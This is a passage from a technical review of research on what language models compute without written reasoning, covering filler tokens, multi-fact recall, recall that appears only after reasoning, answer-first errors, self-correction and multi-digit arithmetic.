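To benefit from filler, a model must compute something at one position that it will use only at a later one. Training can encourage this because each time a model learns to predict a word, training also adjusts the computations at earlier positions that contributed to the prediction.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways a model can come to have information at an earlier position that is useful later. In "pre-caching", the model computes something there that is useful only later. In "breadcrumbs", the information that helps to predict the next word also helps later. To separate the two, they trained models without letting later predictions adjust the computations at earlier positions. They found clear evidence of pre-caching on an artificial task. On ordinary text, the results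 pointed more towards breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

A model that stores an exact six at "dozen" might be pre-caching, or computing a result for use at later words. The next word is more likely to be "eggs" than anything that depends on the exact number, so the six does little to help the model predict it. If larger models prepare more results in advance, they should be more likely to have the six ready when they reach "plus seven".

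Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a different kind of preparation in a small model trained on artificial word problems. Before the model wrote the first step of a solution, probes could detect which quantities it would need, as well as relationships between quantities that the question didn't require. The model had prepared a plan but still wrote out the calculations, so this doesn't show that it had the numerical results in advance.

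Greenblatt originally called the use of filler a basic form of "meta-cognition", because the model has to determine what to compute at positions that have no content of their own. Some readers objected that the model might just be running more operations in parallel. Greenblatt replied that he should have added more caveats to the term and that a less interesting explanation was possible.

### Changes in the prompt

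Extra text might also help by changing how a model interprets its task. Greenblatt's prompt announced that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, which might have signalled that a correct answer was especially important. In response to this objection, Greenblatt tried several versions with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
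| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Filler without any explanation | 50.4% |
| No filler, but the prompt promises it | 45.8% |

Accuracy rose only when the filler was present, and its description made almost no difference. The kind of filler also mattered little. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of Latin placeholder text.

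Opus 4.5 added recalled numbers correctly 64.7% of the time when the prompt stated the question once and gave no solved examples. Stating the question five times raised this to 84.7%, almost the same as the 85.7% it reached with both repeats and ten solved examples. Repeats could therefore replace the examples, but Greenblatt did not know why. Rereading the question may have helped the model work out what kind of answer to give, as well as calculate it.

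The 64.7% accuracy leaves about 35 points of errors, but 20 of those points disappeared without any written reasoning, so it would be misleading to attribute all 35 to a failure to use recalled numbers. Opus 4.5's remaining errors, about 15% of the sums, are better evidence of trouble combining the facts.

### Possible hidden reasoning and narrow templates

Gemini 3 Pro had no setting that turned off its reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its response, which usually made it answer at once, and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. The service Greenblatt used to access Gemini might sometimes have failed to return the reasoning, so Gemini might have reasoned before some answers that were counted as immediate. Greenblatt put the chance that this had significantly inflated Gemini's scores at slightly under 10%.

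There is good evidence that Gemini wasn't using hidden reasoning. It scored near chance on four-hop questions, which it should often have solved with such reasoning. Greenblatt also limited responses to 20 tokens, which left little room to reason, and raising the limit did not substantially change the scores. The Claude results aren't affected by this issue, because those models' reasoning can be switched off.

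The questions also covered a narrow range of subjects. Most of the chains came from a few templates about elements, US states, ages at death, and winners of Nobel Prizes, Oscars and the Miss America contest. A model that knows one of these subjects particularly well could score higher without being better at combining facts in general.

When Greenblatt used only facts that seemed more familiar, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggested that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, who did not appear in the easier set. Both models' accuracy could therefore be quite different for other kinds of facts. "Half a dozen" is more familiar than anything in either set, so on this evidence it should be easier to use.

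### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is much better at answering immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that, without chain of thought ("no-CoT"), it solved 77.1% of 897 competition problems, which appear to come from Greenblatt's set. It also got every question right in a test with chains of up to ten lookups, and all 500 in an arithmetic test. The service reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 responses collected for the filler tests.

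Filler still helped Astra on some tests where it had room to improve. A count to 10 raised its accuracy on the competition problems by 2.1 percentage points, and a count to 500 raised it by 12.4. On a test of difficult science questions, the count to 500 added 3.7 points to a score of 89.4%. But on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, a count to 10 lowered the score by 14.2 points.

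Subramani compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, most of which required several recalled facts. In one group, the model had to recall which inventor a capital city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions described the city indirectly.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
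|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 50 tries at one question, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani estimates that Astra can combine about four or five facts when some of them are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Subramani made up many of the questions for this test, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

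Astra may not be a standard transformer. Subramani describes it as a looped model, but Raschka calls the accounts of its architecture rumours in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*. Subramani suspects that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, as it did in the small looped models of Zhang and colleagues. According to Subramani, OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence. If Astra does loop, its success doesn't show that a standard transformer could do the same.

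## Single facts that a model recalls only after writing

A model can fail to give a fact immediately even when the question requires no second lookup or arithmetic. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning first, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". When it could reason first, it correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Experiments from 2026 indicate that strong models have stored most of the facts they fail to recall immediately. Writing seems to help by letting the model do more computation before it answers and by producing related facts that prompt the missing one.

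### Reasoning compared with repeated attempts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3 (32B), all of which let users switch reasoning on or off. They used 1,000 difficult questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions items followed four templates: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book and who someone's spouse is.

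They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right,

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 2 right answers in 100, for example, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%.

Reasoning raised pass@*k* for all three models on both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew with *k*. In some cases reasoning nearly doubled the score, as for Qwen3 on SimpleQA-Verified. This suggests that reasoning does more than make likely answers more likely, since otherwise repeated attempts without reasoning should catch up as *k* grows.

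However, a high *k* also makes varied guessing more likely to succeed. If the answer is one of 21 possible years, 100 random guesses will include it more than 99% of the time. The four templates mostly avoid this problem because they allow very many possible answers. Reasoning also improved accuracy on single attempts, so guessing can't explain the whole gain.

Breaking questions into steps doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning either, since about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one fact. The more complex questions did not benefit noticeably more, though there were few of them.

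### More room to compute

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether extra tokens help regardless of their content by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The table shows accuracy on single attempts. The last row leaves out 25 and 39 of the 1,000 questions, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
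|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

On single attempts, the meaningless text therefore produced most of the improvement. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to its content, but they base this on pass@*k* over many attempts, where the meaningless text fell further short of real reasoning.

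Some of the improvement could come from the reasoning mode, if the model's training favoured that mode. A single "Let me think." also puts the model in reasoning mode, but it worked less well than the repeated version, so length matters too. The repeated phrase is filler, and as in Greenblatt's tests, adding more did not always help. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

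In one case, the model had to give the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the right year, with it. The reasoning contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web, which the model could not do. The model also answered 2018 with the repeated phrase, but it answered incorrectly with the single phrase. Because the two years are so close, one correct answer could easily be luck.

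### Related facts as prompts

The model's reasoning rarely contained a chain of logical steps, but it often mentioned facts related to the question. To test whether these facts helped, Gekhman and colleagues used another model to extract them, then removed any that repeated the question or gave the answer. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as part of the prompt with reasoning off or in place of its reasoning.

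Both versions did considerably better than meaningless text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list worked as well as the full reasoning and used far fewer tokens. Putting the facts in the prompt still helped after the experimenters removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

For the question about Nepal, the list named the other nine kings. With that list and no reasoning, the model correctly named the tenth king, but with meaningless text instead of the list, it named the seventh. This example isn't purely about recall, because the list also saves the model from counting to the tenth king.

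The facts may also have helped more than a neutral list on the same subject would, because the model may have already settled on an answer in its reasoning and then recalled facts that pointed to it. Such facts would still hint at the answer with its name removed.

In a related experiment, Ying, Yang and colleagues (*From Storage to Access*, 2026) trained a model to write linking facts for an untrained copy of itself, and the copy then answered more questions correctly. They estimate that direct questions could have elicited at most half of those facts. But most of the training questions required combining facts, so better recall of single facts explains only part of the benefit.

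### False facts along the way

The facts that a model writes before its answer can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check these facts in 100 attempts at each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts whose facts were all correct and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

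Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after correct ones. If false facts made no difference, the fitted line should have a slope of about 1, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because some questions had as few as ten attempts in a group, and random variation in the accuracy after correct facts also flattens the line. A false fact may also be a symptom of poor recall in that attempt rather than the cause of the wrong answer. Inserting false facts into otherwise correct reasoning would directly test whether they cause wrong answers.

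Gekhman and colleagues estimated that keeping only attempts whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But anyone who can check every fact with a web search could usually search for the answer instead.

### Stored facts and recallable facts

If a model states a fact only after reasoning, it must have stored that fact, unless it guessed or inferred the answer. Calderon and colleagues test this more directly by checking whether a fact is stored before checking whether the model can recall it. In their test, a model has stored the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the band Love and Money if it can name him after reading the Wikipedia text that comes before the fact. It knows the fact if it can connect him and the band without that text, in both directions and in two wordings.

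The table divides all the facts by this test. Some stored facts were not recalled directly, and "Recovered" is the share of those that the model recalled with reasoning, calculated from the published shares. The rows don't quite add up to 100%, because a model occasionally got a fact right with reasoning even though it did not seem to have stored it.

| Model | Recalled directly | Only with reasoning | Stored, never recalled | Not stored | Recovered |
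|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 4% |

When the strongest models fail to recall a fact, they have usually stored it. Larger Gemma 3 models stored far more facts than smaller ones, but the share of facts that they had stored and could not recall also grew.

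The definitions widen the difference between stored and known facts. A fact counts as "stored" if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as "known" only if it succeeds on all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time. The passage, about 100 words long, also provides the room for computation and the related facts that help recall in *Thinking to Recall*. A narrower comparison that leaves out the reversed questions avoids part of the problem. Without reasoning, GPT-5 could answer both wordings of the question that followed the order of the original text for 82.9% of its stored facts, and it failed on the other 17% or so.

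The reversed questions were harder. GPT-5 answered 74% of them correctly, but reasoning narrowed the difference from 9 points to 2. When the models only had to choose from four options, reversed questions were generally no harder than the others. The models could evidently recognise the connection in both directions, even when they could not produce the answer. The two wordings made no significant difference on average.

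Obscure facts were also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts, but only 63.3% of the stored obscure ones. Reasoning added 11 points for popular facts and 20 for obscure ones.

Models trained to reason were right more consistently when they reasoned. More varied answers could make at least one of the eight attempts more likely to be right, but they would not make a model more consistent. The larger Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right nearly every time.

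The models might also have inferred the facts instead of recalling them. By reasoning, models trained to reason produced 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they had not recalled directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference supports recall, though not conclusively, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

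### Improving recall with a cue or training

Models do not necessarily reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested whether adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt would help models that already reason by default. They also trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. The table shows how often that model's response contained the correct answer.

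| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning suppressed | 45.2% | 24.6% |
| Default reasoning | 60.1% | 30.7% |
| Default reasoning with the cue | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| After training, without the cue | 70.0% | 34.9% |
| After training, with the cue | 70.6% | 36.5% |

The cue added 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, but only the first gain was statistically significant. The average gain across four models was 0.8 points. In mathematics, the cue lowered the accuracy of three models. Ma and Hewitt conclude from this contrast that models reason less well by default about facts than about mathematics. The contrast doesn't hold for GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested, which gained 1.2 points in mathematics, slightly more than on either set of factual questions.

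Training helped much more than the cue. The training questions came from TriviaQA, which may partly explain why the gain was larger on TriviaQA. Training the model to imitate its own successful reasoning raised its score on that dataset only to 63.8%.

The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer on average but not obviously better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's reasoning was just the right answer, Rudyard Kipling. In such cases, training may have improved the model's immediate recall more than its reasoning.

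Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reasoning* that training can improve immediate recall. They rewarded models for answering correctly without reasoning, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 35% to 50% for Qwen2.5 (72B). Asking the smaller models to reason in writing, without this training, helped less. Some of the improvement may come from learning what sort of answer the questions called for, but most of it carried over to other sets of questions.

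With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models did almost as well as the trained ones. Training therefore seems mainly to have made right answers more likely, rather than to have added new facts. After training, the models correctly answered 6 to 13% of the questions that they had previously failed in all 128 attempts. Those failures don't prove that a model lacked the fact, because an answer with a probability of 2.3% would be absent from 128 attempts about 5% of the time.

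### When a model can be said to know a fact

Whether a model "knows" a fact that it recalls only sometimes depends partly on the definition of knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared five philosophical definitions in *Defining Knowledge* and found that researchers often credit a model with a fact if it completes a single sentence correctly. By that standard, a model knows the capital of Germany if it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", even if it answers "Hamburg" when the wording changes. Two stricter definitions exclude lucky guesses. One requires a true belief that is consistent with the model's other beliefs, and the other requires some justification.

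Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead treat knowledge as a matter of degree. They pair each right answer to a question with each wrong one and calculate

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

A candidate answer's score can come from the model's output or from a probe of its hidden states. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 (9B) strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. Two right and four wrong candidates made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. *K*, the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher, was 3/8 using the probability of the model writing each answer, 5/8 using the model's judgement of whether each answer was true, and 8/8 using the probe.

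For about 9% of questions across three models, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts. As with the number comparisons, the probe was trained on the task, so its success doesn't show that the model could use the same information. In the Volvo case, a probe that favoured answers containing a word from the question would also have ranked both right answers first.

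If a model gives the right answer in most attempts and across different wordings, but only after reasoning, it is fair to say that it knows the fact but must write before recalling it. If it succeeds only after reading the original passage, it is more accurate to say that it has stored the fact, because it can't recall it from an ordinary question. One right answer in 100 attempts is little evidence of either when there are only 20 plausible answers and stronger evidence when there are thousands, but even then a user who sees a single answer can't rely on it.

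The distinction also affects the conditional gap. If a small model can recall that a gross is 144 only after some reasoning, counting that fact as known would make a failure of recall look like a failure to use a recalled number.

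## Answers fixed by their first word or first digit

Written reasoning can't improve an answer that comes before it. If a model opens with "No" and then explains why, it chose the "No" in a single pass, and the explanation tends to fit that choice even when the choice is wrong. Multiplication raises a similar problem, because a model usually writes the first digit of a product before the later ones, and carries from the later digits can change the first.

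### Wrong openings and false justifications

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 500 questions of each of three kinds:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (the answer was always yes);
- whether any US senator both represented a certain state and attended a certain college (always no);
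- whether a series of flights connects two cities, given a list of 12 one-way flights (always no).

GPT-4 began its answers with yes or no 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%, although the prompts did not ask them to. Whenever that first word was wrong, the model went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no.

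The table shows how often each model was wrong, and how many of its false justifications it rejected when asked about them separately.

| Questions | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-4 rejected | ChatGPT wrong | ChatGPT rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 74.8% | 92.5% | 67.8% | 36.9% |
| Senators | 87.0% | 74.3% | 30.6% | 68.6% |
| Flights | 88.4% | 94.3% | 82.0% | 96.6% |
| Average | 83.4% | 87.0% | 60.1% | 67.4% |

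(The paper's count for ChatGPT's senators, 98 of 153, works out at 64.1% instead of 68.6%.)

Adding "Let's think step by step" cut GPT-4's average error rate to 3.9% and ChatGPT's to 9.4%, so the models could usually find the answer if they wrote out their reasoning first. In 55 of the 58 cases where GPT-4 still erred, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. An early error in the reasoning can therefore lead to a wrong answer, just as a wrong first word can.

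### What the models knew at the first word

The rejections suggest that lack of knowledge did not cause the models' false claims, but they don't show that the models already had the answer to the original question. A model can reject 13 as a factor of 9677 with one division, but to establish that 9677 is prime, it has to rule out all 25 primes below 100. Similarly, GPT-4 knew that the senator John P. Hale had attended Bowdoin College, but it could use that fact only once it had considered Hale. The knowledge became useful after the opening of the answer because the justification supplied a specific claim to check.

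Zhang and colleagues attribute the wrong openings to limited computation, since a transformer probably can't solve large prime and flight problems in one pass. But a model that couldn't work out the answer would guess and be right about half the time, whereas GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time. It must have been strongly biased towards "no" for primes and "yes" for senators and flights. Choosing its words more randomly barely helped, and the error rate was 81.7% at the most random setting.

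Because all questions of the same type had the same right answer, the study can't show whether the first word contained any information about the particular number or senator. Mixing in numbers that aren't prime would test this. The separate checks have the same weakness. All the claims were false, so a model inclined to answer "no" would have rejected many of them even if it couldn't tell they were false.

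### Answer first or reasoning first

Newer studies ask the same model for the answer and the reasoning in both orders. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) hid the values of three or four variables in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asked for the result of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5 (7B) got 91.8% right when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first.

The model and the questions were the same, so missing knowledge can't explain this 62-point drop. But the drop isn't a conditional gap, because the researchers didn't select formulas that the model could calculate immediately from given values. Some of the formulas, such as (X − Y × Z) × W with values up to 100, are hard to calculate in one pass even when the values are given.

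A formatting instruction can accidentally cause the same loss. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to structure a model's reasoning stopped working when the model had to state its conclusion first.

However, answering first is sometimes better. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters chose among statements about an image. Moving the answer ahead of the reasoning corrected 29 of its 500 choices and made eight correct ones wrong. The paper suggests that reasoning about a wrong statement can draw the model towards it, which is plausible for a task that depends more on what the model sees than on a series of steps.

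Scoring can also make reasoning look worse than it is. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that answers were harder to extract from replies that began with reasoning. In the *HALDETECT* work, 3.2% of one model's reasoning-first replies ended before giving an answer, but excluding them hardly changed the result.

### Taking back a wrong opening

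A model can't delete a wrong first word, but it can correct it in the next sentence. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often three open models do so. They had each model continue from its own wrong answers, using only those that contradicted what the model said when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born.

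| Model | Answers with two conditions | Children of celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The figures are the shares of wrong answers that each model took back. On the first set of questions, Llama ended its reply straight after the answer 74% of the time. Adding the word "is" after the name, which forced the sentence to continue, raised the share it took back from 25.8% to 57.4%. On the second set, this made no real difference.

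Yang and Jia also trained probes on unrelated questions to tell true answers from false ones. The probes were poor at detecting errors in the models' own answers but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. When the models answered, their hidden states apparently represented many wrong answers as right, even though the models could later give facts that contradicted those answers.

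Shifting the hidden states towards "false" made all three models take back more than 70% of their answers, but it did not help them recognise errors. In one version of the test, about half of the answers that Llama took back were right. Fine-tuning worked better. It raised the share of wrong answers that Llama took back on the first set to 84.5%, and 78% of its retractions were justified.

A model may be less willing to correct an error in its own reply than the same error from someone else. To measure this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the model's reply or in the user's message, and calculated

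blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after own error / accuracy after user's error).

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary datasets of model answers contain hardly any self-corrections, while datasets of reasoning contain many. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8B) on 5,306 examples of reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%.

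Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. With reasoning off, Qwen3 (32B) recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own reply, but from 79.3% when "Wait" followed them. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4%. Anyone relying on such a cue would first need to know how often it makes a model abandon a right answer.

These errors were planted. When Tsui used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them when they appeared in a user's message. GPT-4's 87% in the snowballing study is much higher partly because the follow-up questions singled out one false claim and the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers lead to easily checked claims.

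### Carries and the first digit

People usually multiply from right to left. For 34 × 3, they compute 4 × 3 = 12, write the 2 and carry the 1, then compute 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 to get 102. For 33 × 3, nothing carries and the answer is 99. A model that writes one digit at a time from the left has to begin with 1 in the first case and 9 in the second, so it must account for the carry before it writes anything. Llama 3 has single tokens for numbers up to 999, so it can write "102" at once, but it must then produce all three digits in one pass.

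"Half a dozen plus seven" is easier in this respect, because adding seven to any number from 3 to 12 gives a sum that begins with 1. A model that writes digit by digit could therefore write the 1 of 13 with only a rough idea of how many "half a dozen" is, then work out that it is exactly six in the next pass, when it needs to write the 3.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested how far ahead models look for carries. They proposed that models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so they carry into the hundreds only because the units carry into the tens. A model that looks ahead only to the tens would have to guess whether the answer begins with 3 or 4.

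Mistral (7B) and Gemma (7B) made most of their first-digit errors when the tens digits added up to 9. While the models were writing the first digit, probes identified the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Llama 3 (8B) made similar errors with six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens of three digits each.

Baeumel and colleagues calculated that one-digit lookahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the models' 94.6 to 98.0%. But they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give about 95% accuracy. Gemma's higher accuracy of 97 to 98% suggests that it sometimes uses more than one digit of lookahead.

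Writing the answer backwards removes the need to look ahead, because each carry comes from digits the model has already written. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) compared the two orders in a small model trained to add three-digit numbers. With 10,000 examples, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85% in the normal order, but the model learned to add perfectly with the digits reversed. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) found that reversing the digits also consistently improved multiplication.

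A model can learn the first digit of an answer early, even though that digit can depend on all the others. *Shattered Compositionality* reports that small transformers learned addition from the first digit down, and multiplication by a single digit from both ends inwards. This is plausible because the rough size of the numbers usually determines the first digit, and long chains of carries are rare.

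### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues at the University of Chicago and other institutions studied models that multiplied two four-digit numbers and wrote all digits in reverse, starting with the units. After ordinary training on 80,800 examples, a two-layer model got about 81% of the individual digits right but less than 1% of the complete products. A 12-layer model did no better. The order of writing can't explain this failure, since the models didn't have to write the product's leading digit first.

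The difficulty lies in the middle digits. Number the digits of the two factors *a* and *b* from the right, starting at zero. The running sum at position *k* is then

running sum = (all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carry from position *k* − 1.

At each position, the last digit of the sum goes into the answer and the rest carries over. In 34 × 12, position 0 gives 4 × 2 = 8. Position 1 gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, so 0 goes into the answer and 1 carries over. Position 2 gives 3 × 1 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. With four-digit factors, a middle position can require four products and a carry that depends on all the earlier positions. The ordinary model learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, and never learned the four in between.

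An identical two-layer model reached 100% when trained differently. At first, its training examples included the written partial products and running sums. The researchers then removed these steps a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer remained.

Bai and colleagues traced which positions this model's attention read from. At various positions, the first layer combined one digit from each factor and stored their product. Before the model wrote a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieved the products it needed from those positions. For the answer digit at position 2, these included *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂. Probes could also read the running sum far more accurately from this model than from the ordinary one.

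The researchers then trained a two-layer model without any written steps but with a second objective,

total loss = loss on the written digits + λ × error in predicting the running sums,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. A simple regression on the output of two attention heads made the predictions. This model got 99% of the products right.

Two layers are therefore enough for the calculation, and the ordinary model failed because it did not learn the right intermediate results during training. The added objective is specific to multiplication, since it trains the model to compute a particular quantity. Scale may also help. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%.

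*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the failure to writing numbers in a single line, which separates digits that belong together. When the digits were arranged in a two-dimensional grid, a model with 321 parameters was enough for multiplication. But the grid pairs each digit of one factor with each digit of the other in advance, which is much of what the ordinary model had failed to learn.

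### Separating order from computation

A model may get the first token wrong because it has to choose that token before writing something that would have helped. It may also get it wrong because one pass isn't enough computation to work out the answer. Reversing the digits changes the order of writing without adding any passes, while filler tokens add computation but keep the answer before any reasoning. Asking for reasoning first changes both the order and the amount of computation, so neither the snowballing study nor the 62-point drop in Qwen2.5 can be used to separate the two causes.

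Diffusion language models allow a more direct test. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes, in any order, so the first word of an answer need not be chosen first. Yu and colleagues tested one such model, LLaDA (8B), on their hidden-variable questions, both letting it choose the order and making it fill the blanks strictly from left to right.

| Model | Order of filling | Reasoning first | Answer first |
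|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA (8B) | left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| LLaDA (8B) | most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% |

When LLaDA could fill in its output in any order, it completed harder answers later. It completed the answer to X + Y + Z after about 10 of 256 passes, and the answer to the hardest formula after about 203. Letting it choose the order added 10 points when the answer came first on the page and 5 points when the reasoning came first, so only about half of the 10-point gain is specific to putting the answer first.

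Even when LLaDA had to fill in the blanks from left to right, its score dropped by 17 points when it answered before reasoning, compared with 62 for Qwen. The order of filling therefore can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that LLaDA can compute at all the blank positions from the beginning, much as other models can with filler. Qwen's score also had more room to drop, because it was much higher when Qwen reasoned first.

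*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of order more strictly. The researchers turned 640 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and gave the models 280 blanks for reasoning, followed by one for the answer's letter. Without intervention, the models filled in the letter very early. In one condition, the researchers kept the letter blank until pass 140 of 281. In the other, they held back a single reasoning token that the model would have filled in at about the same time as the letter.

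| Model | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA (8B) | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream (7B) | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Both conditions used the same number of passes, so the improvement comes from choosing the letter later. Because each pass starts from the text filled in so far, a delayed answer can draw on reasoning that an early one can't. The effect may differ in size in ordinary replies, because reserving a blank for the letter made the models choose it unusually early.

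Letting a model choose the order in which it fills in a reply can also lower its accuracy. When LLaDA (8B) had 512 blanks to fill on competition maths problems, it fixed its answer before half of its reasoning was in place in 73.9% of replies, even though the reasoning came first on the page. Its accuracy rose by 8 points when Yeom and colleagues made it fill the blanks roughly from left to right.
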